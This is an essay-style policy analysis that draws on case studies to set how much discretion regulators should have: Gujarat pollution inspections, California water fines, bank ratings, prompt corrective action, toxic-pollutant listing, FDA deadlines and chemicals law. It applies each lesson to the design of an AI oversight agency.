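The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, in western India, can order a polluting factory to close or have its electricity cut off. It has too few inspectors to visit every plant often, so its officials choose which ones to inspect. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the board to measure the value of this discretion.

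The experiment began in August 2009 and covered 960 plants. The board inspected half of them as usual and roughly doubled its inspections of the other half, but it had to assign the extra visits at random. According to the *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* (2018), the officials who decided on punishments did not know which group a plant belonged to.

Doubling the number of inspections raised the share of pollution readings that met the legal standard by less than 4 percentage points, from about 61 per cent at ordinary plants in the final survey. *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, published by Microeconomic Insights, explains that the board punishes only the worst polluters, and its officials were already visiting many of those. The extra visits found more plants slightly over the limit, but no more with readings above five times the limit.

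When officials chose which plants to inspect, half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those they expected to pollute most could receive ten. Duflo and colleagues estimated that these inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

Separate evidence suggests that officials had useful information about which plants polluted heavily. The researchers measured pollution in the final survey without telling the board the results. Over the next year, the board visited plants at five or more times the limit about 0.67 more times, on average, than compliant plants. The researchers had allowed for the board's own recent readings and penalties, so officials must have had another source of information, perhaps complaints from neighbours.

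The threefold estimate is less secure than the experimental results because it comes from a model that assumes officials choose inspections to reduce pollution as much as possible. An official who spared a friend's factory would violate that assumption. The study is therefore better evidence of officials' knowledge than of their motives.

Even so, they knew little, because they had to judge a year's pollution from a couple of half-hour visits. Better measurement may not help unless the law lets officials use it. In a later trial in Gujarat, plants installed sensors that measured emissions continuously, and some sent the readings to the board. 3ie (2020), which funds studies of development programmes, suggested that firms may not have responded because the board could not yet punish them based on those readings. But the comparison plants also had sensors and may have cleaned up too.

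An AI agency would have less need to choose whom to inspect, because it could examine every leading developer each year. It would still have to choose which dangers to look for in each model, and the Gujarat result is a reason not to specify every test in advance.

A related experiment by the same four economists, published in 2013, applies more directly to AI safety bodies. Plants in Gujarat chose and paid their own private auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the limit when true emissions were typically higher. The researchers assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and checked a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

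Bad incentives caused that problem, and having few clients could make it worse, because an assessor with five possible clients has more to lose by offending one than an assessor with 500. The FRONTIER Act would let each very large developer choose its own assessor, so Congress has good reason to consider assigning assessors at random.

### Setting fines for water pollution

California's nine regional water boards have wide discretion over fines. They may consider a plant's ability to pay, its past conduct and the sensitivity of the river it pollutes, so plants that commit similar violations can pay quite different amounts. The boards may be favouring some plants, or they may be using knowledge that no general rule could include.

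Kang and Silveira (2021), in *Understanding Disparities in Punishment*, tried to separate these explanations using records from 228 sewage-treatment plants between 2000 and 2014. Around 2006, the state introduced a new computer system and a central enforcement office, and the boards began fining more of the violations they found. Kang and Silveira used the plants' response to estimate their compliance costs, then inferred from each board's fines how much that board valued compliance.

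Differences in the plants' costs explained most of the variation in fines. If every plant had faced a regulator with the same typical preferences, the spread of fines would have narrowed by only 11 per cent, and even that change was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Kang and Silveira also simulated several other arrangements:

| Simulated policy | Change in violations | Change in average fines |
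|---|---|---|
| One schedule of fines for all plants | −6% | +1% |
| A fixed amount per violation, set separately for each plant | −6% | +16% |
| A regulator who values compliance very highly at every plant | −51% | +77% |

The single schedule would reduce violations overall for almost the same fines, but it would increase them at major plants and at those that pose a high threat to water quality. Kang and Silveira also found that fines tailored to each plant could achieve the same 6 per cent fall in violations while costing plants 2.5 per cent less in total. This is a small advantage for discretion, and a legislature that cared about equal treatment might reasonably give it up.

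The fixed fine per violation does more harm because it stops a board from being lenient with occasional offenders and raising fines sharply for persistent ones. A rule can therefore do more harm by controlling how officials respond to violations than by making them treat firms alike.

The last row of the table concerns bias. A board might put a low value on compliance because local residents do, or because its officials are corrupt or lazy, and the study cannot show which. Based on the imaginary strict regulator, bad incentives could account for at most about half of the violations, and possibly none.

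California had also tried to limit the boards' discretion with a rule. Since 2000 they have had to fine plants at least $3,000 for each serious violation and for repeated minor ones. But they penalised only 42 per cent of the covered violations from 2000 to 2002 within four years. By 2007 they had a backlog of more than 12,000 violations, according to Treves, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do mandatory minimum penalties and penalty relief work?*. The boards were short of staff and reliable data, and the law set no deadline for collecting the fines. In 2008 the state ran a campaign offering polluters quick settlements, which dealt with 99 per cent of the backlog by March 2009.

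Once fines became likely, private companies filed far fewer late reports, but public sewage plants did not clearly reduce their pollution compared with plants in 33 other states. Filing a report on time costs little, but reducing pollution can cost far more than the fines. Pismo Beach, for example, incurred about $375,000 in fines between 2000 and 2005, and the overhaul that solved its problem cost $14 million.

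This finding weakens Kang and Silveira's estimates, which depend on plants having responded to tougher enforcement. They compared California's plants before and after the 2006 changes, but not with plants in other states. Treves and colleagues did make that comparison, although they studied a slightly later campaign and measured pollution differently. One of them works for the state water board, but the result does not make the board look good.

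The main problem with the mandatory fines was that the boards lacked the capacity to impose them. They usually knew about violations, because plants reported 95 per cent of the recorded ones themselves. An AI agency that oversees a handful of developers is unlikely to build up a backlog of 12,000 cases. But it could still repeat the other mistake of setting fines too low, because an amount that Congress fixes today may soon be trivial compared with the cost of delaying a model.

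### Rating the same banks

A bank chartered by an American state has both a state and a federal regulator. Since the mid-1990s, the two have taken turns examining many of these banks every 12 or 18 months. Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (best) to 5, known as CAMELS after its six parts: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Both regulators apply the same criteria, and the bank can't choose which one examines it.

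*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare how strict state and federal examiners were with the same bank. The study covered examinations from 1996 to 2010 of state banks with less than $10 billion in assets and a rating of 3 or better, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners raised ratings more often, which partly undid the federal decisions. The gap appeared in all six parts of the rating and was widest for management, which probably leaves examiners the most room for judgement.

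Leniency seems to have contributed to bank failures. States with more lenient examiners had higher failure rates, and a bank was more likely to fail later if its two regulators had disagreed more. State examiners tended to be most lenient where local unemployment was high and where their departments lacked money and skilled staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of corruption, or of examiners going easy on banks that might later hire them. State regulators therefore had an incentive to protect local jobs, and they were also short of expertise.

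The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) strongly objected to an early draft. CSBS (2012) wrote that state and federal examiners share information and often work together, so a rating rarely belongs to one agency alone. It also rejected the idea that the harsher rating must be correct, arguing that ratings require judgement and that state regulators understand local conditions.

The first objection does not explain the results, since cooperation should have made the two sets of ratings more alike. The second objection is stronger. The link with later failures suggests that state examiners were too lenient on average, but a state with a weak economy could have had both more lenient examiners and more failures without one causing the other. The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) says that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective, while the draft said that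 it does.

A Commerce Department that wants American AI companies to grow is like a state examiner who worries about local jobs. A legislature could copy the bank study by having two bodies test the same models separately and publish their disagreements. Measuring either body's average bias would take a long time with only a few models a year, but outsiders could investigate even a single large disagreement.

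### Forcing action against failing banks

During the 1980s, American regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the eventual losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with a law on "prompt corrective action", which made regulators respond as a bank's capital fell. Capital is roughly the value of a bank's assets minus its debts. One of the law's measures, the leverage ratio, compares capital with total assets:

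| Category | Leverage ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to below 5% | Needs a waiver to accept deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | Must produce a plan to raise capital and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Regulator must intervene further, for example by forcing a sale of shares |
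| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% or less | Regulator must normally take over the bank within 90 days |

Congress required the last threshold to be at least 2 per cent but let regulators set most of the other numbers. They could also delay a takeover if the federal deposit insurer agreed that another course would be better. Regulators had a lot of freedom while a bank was healthy and much less as it approached failure.

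In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how the law had worked during the 2008 financial crisis. Every bank that went through the process because of low capital and then failed caused a loss to the insurance fund. As a share of assets, these losses were similar to those from failed banks that had never gone through the process. Regulators told the auditors that it still encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly.

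The law relied on banks' official capital, which reacts too slowly. A bank can postpone recognising that a borrower won't repay, so its official capital often stays high until it is close to failure. In 2017 the economists Rebel Cole and Lawrence White estimated that closing banks earlier, based on a measure that counted bad loans more promptly, would have saved the insurance fund more than a third of what commercial-bank failures cost it between 2007 and 2014.

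Silicon Valley Bank failed without setting off the trigger. The bank had bought long-term bonds whose market value fell as interest rates rose. At the end of 2022, its unrealised losses on the bonds it planned to keep until they matured were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its equity of about $16 billion. Accounting rules let it ignore those losses when it calculated its capital, so it still counted as well capitalised. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and California's regulator closed the bank the next morning.

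Supervisors who could use their own judgement did not do much better. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure found that the bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had missed how serious some problems were and had been slow to make the bank fix others. Staff also described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting.

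The 1991 law was meant to fix regulators' incentives, but it could only do so when the number it relied on, capital, showed the danger in time. A compute threshold has a similar weakness. In 2011 the auditors suggested considering triggers besides capital, which seems right for AI too. A law could require action after a bad test result, a serious incident or an assessor's warning, so that one trigger might catch a danger another missed. More triggers would also cause more false alarms, so the first response should be mild.

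### Listing toxic air pollutants

The Clean Air Act of 1970 left the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) largely free to choose which toxic air pollutants to regulate. The agency had to list substances that could cause death or serious illness, and then limit their emissions with "an ample margin of safety". By 1990 it had listed eight substances and set limits for seven of them.

The agency had more discretion over which substances to list than over what to do after listing them. Once it listed a substance, it had about a year to set a limit that provided an ample margin of safety. Many of the candidates cause cancer, and scientists could not identify a safe level of exposure to them. The agency might therefore have had to ban all emissions of a listed substance, which would have closed whole industries. Officials could avoid that result by not listing the substance.

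In 1990, Congress wrote a list of 189 pollutants into the statute and told the agency to base its first round of limits on what the cleanest plants were already achieving. In most industries, existing plants had to do at least as well as the average of the best 12 per cent. Officials could calculate that average by measuring emissions, without determining a safe dose for each chemical.

The new system produced far more regulation. The agency issued 96 standards for large sources, although it finished about four years after the final deadline in 2000. It estimated that emissions of toxic air pollutants fell by about three-quarters between 1990 and 2017, though rules on cars and fuels also contributed to that fall.

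Congress also let the agency add pollutants to the list, but the agency added none until January 2022, when it listed 1-bromopropane, an industrial solvent. It had received petitions to list the solvent more than ten years earlier. The fixed list got a reluctant agency to regulate the dangers that Congress knew about in 1990, but it did little to make officials look for new ones.

The agency had originally delayed because the evidence it needed was hard to get and because it had reason to avoid a conclusion with such drastic consequences. The second problem could easily arise with AI, since officials might hesitate to find a model dangerous if that finding automatically led to a ban.

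Copying the best performers would need some changes for AI. In industries with fewer than 30 plants, the law uses the average of the best five. With five leading AI developers, that average would include all of them and reward nobody for being better. The law's test for new plants is more suitable because they must match the best comparable plant. A statute could require each new model to match the best safeguards already in use, but this would be too weak if no developer had an adequate safeguard.

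### Deadlines for reviewing drugs

A deadline limits only when officials decide, leaving the decision itself to them. In the late 1980s, the FDA often took more than two years to review a new drug. A 1992 law let the agency charge companies fees to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency had to act on 90 per cent of applications within 12 months or face funding cuts, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Deadlines May Compromise Drug Safety by Rushing Approval* (2008). In 1997, Congress shortened the standard review to ten months and kept a six-month deadline for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

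Officials at the US Food and Drug Administration could meet a review deadline by rejecting a drug or asking for more evidence, but they might also approve it too hastily. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, a 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, examined this possibility using the approval times of new drugs reviewed between 1950 and 2004. After the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, approvals bunched in the two months before a deadline. About 14 per cent of the drugs approved in those months later had serious safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of the others.

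The FDA said the data on approval times differed from its own records, and its head of drug evaluation, Janet Woodcock, insisted that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Carpenter then released the raw data with a 151-page memo. He admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, the FDA's most serious kind, but said the agency had missed many itself. In the revised analysis, the rate for other drugs rose from 3 to 5 per cent and the link with deadlines remained, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

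The size of the effect is very uncertain because few drugs had serious problems. In the original analysis, the odds that the FDA or the maker would later withdraw a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high if it was approved just before a deadline, but the plausible range ran from 1.3 to 27.8. Companies also do not submit drugs at random, so difficult drugs might both take longer to review and cause more harm. Carpenter and three other colleagues found the same pattern in a fuller 2012 study. Their evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines may have cut short the last stage of discussion.

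Even if deadlines did cause some bad approvals, they may have been worthwhile. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs under the new system had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. These figures cover the whole system, including the additional reviewers, so they do not show that the deadlines were necessary. Psychiatric Times reported that Carpenter and colleagues recommended relying more on staff and less on deadlines. That could keep much of the speed without rushing decisions.

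The 1992 law gave FDA officials an incentive to finish reviews on time, and some of them probably decided with less information than they could have had. Officials at an AI agency with a 30-day limit could do the same, and the harm would be much harder to detect. The FDA's critics needed data on hundreds of drugs to find a difference, and an agency that reviewed ten models a year might never see enough accidents to learn that its deadline was too short.

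### Burdens of proof in chemicals law

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the EPA restrict or ban any chemical that presented an "unreasonable risk". But the agency had to choose the "least burdensome" restriction that would give adequate protection, and courts had to set the restriction aside if substantial evidence did not support it.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent about ten years preparing a ban on most products containing asbestos, a mineral fibre that causes cancer. It issued the ban in 1989 and estimated that this would save 148 to 202 lives. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban. The court held that the EPA should have started with the mildest option, such as warning labels, and estimated the costs and benefits of each stricter one until it found an adequate restriction, rather than comparing a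 ban only with doing nothing.

The judges also thought some of the benefits were too small. The bans on asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would have cost $200 million to $300 million and saved about seven lives over 13 years. The judges noted that more people would die from toothpicks in that time. It was fair to question the bans on particular products, but the step-by-step analysis that the court required made any ban very expensive to prepare. After the ruling, the agency did not complete another ban on an existing chemical under that section before Congress rewrote the law in 2016.

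The 1976 law also made it hard to find out which chemicals were dangerous. Before ordering tests, the agency generally had to show that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that people had substantial exposure to it. But officials often needed test results to show such a risk. By 2005 they had required testing of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when reviews began in 1979.

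Congress addressed each of these problems in 2016. It removed the "least burdensome" requirement and let the agency order tests when it needed the results to evaluate a chemical. The agency must now ignore costs when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable, and consider them only when it chooses a restriction. Congress also set deadlines, normally up to three and a half years for an evaluation and two more years for a restriction.

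The new law allowed the agency to act, but the agency still acted slowly. It finished only one of its first ten evaluations on time. It didn't ban the only type of asbestos that companies still imported into the United States until March 2024, nearly eight years after the law passed. The remaining delay was largely because the agency had been given much more work without enough staff to do it.

The old law's main fault was that it required officials to prove too much before they could act, while giving them too little access to information. The same burden would hamper an AI agency more, because developers replace their models within months, whereas a chemical stays the same while officials study it for ten years. Requiring officials to consider milder measures can still be useful if a short explanation is enough. But requiring them to calculate the costs and benefits of every alternative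 would rule out almost any emergency order, and they would have to invent many of the numbers because the field has had so few disasters.
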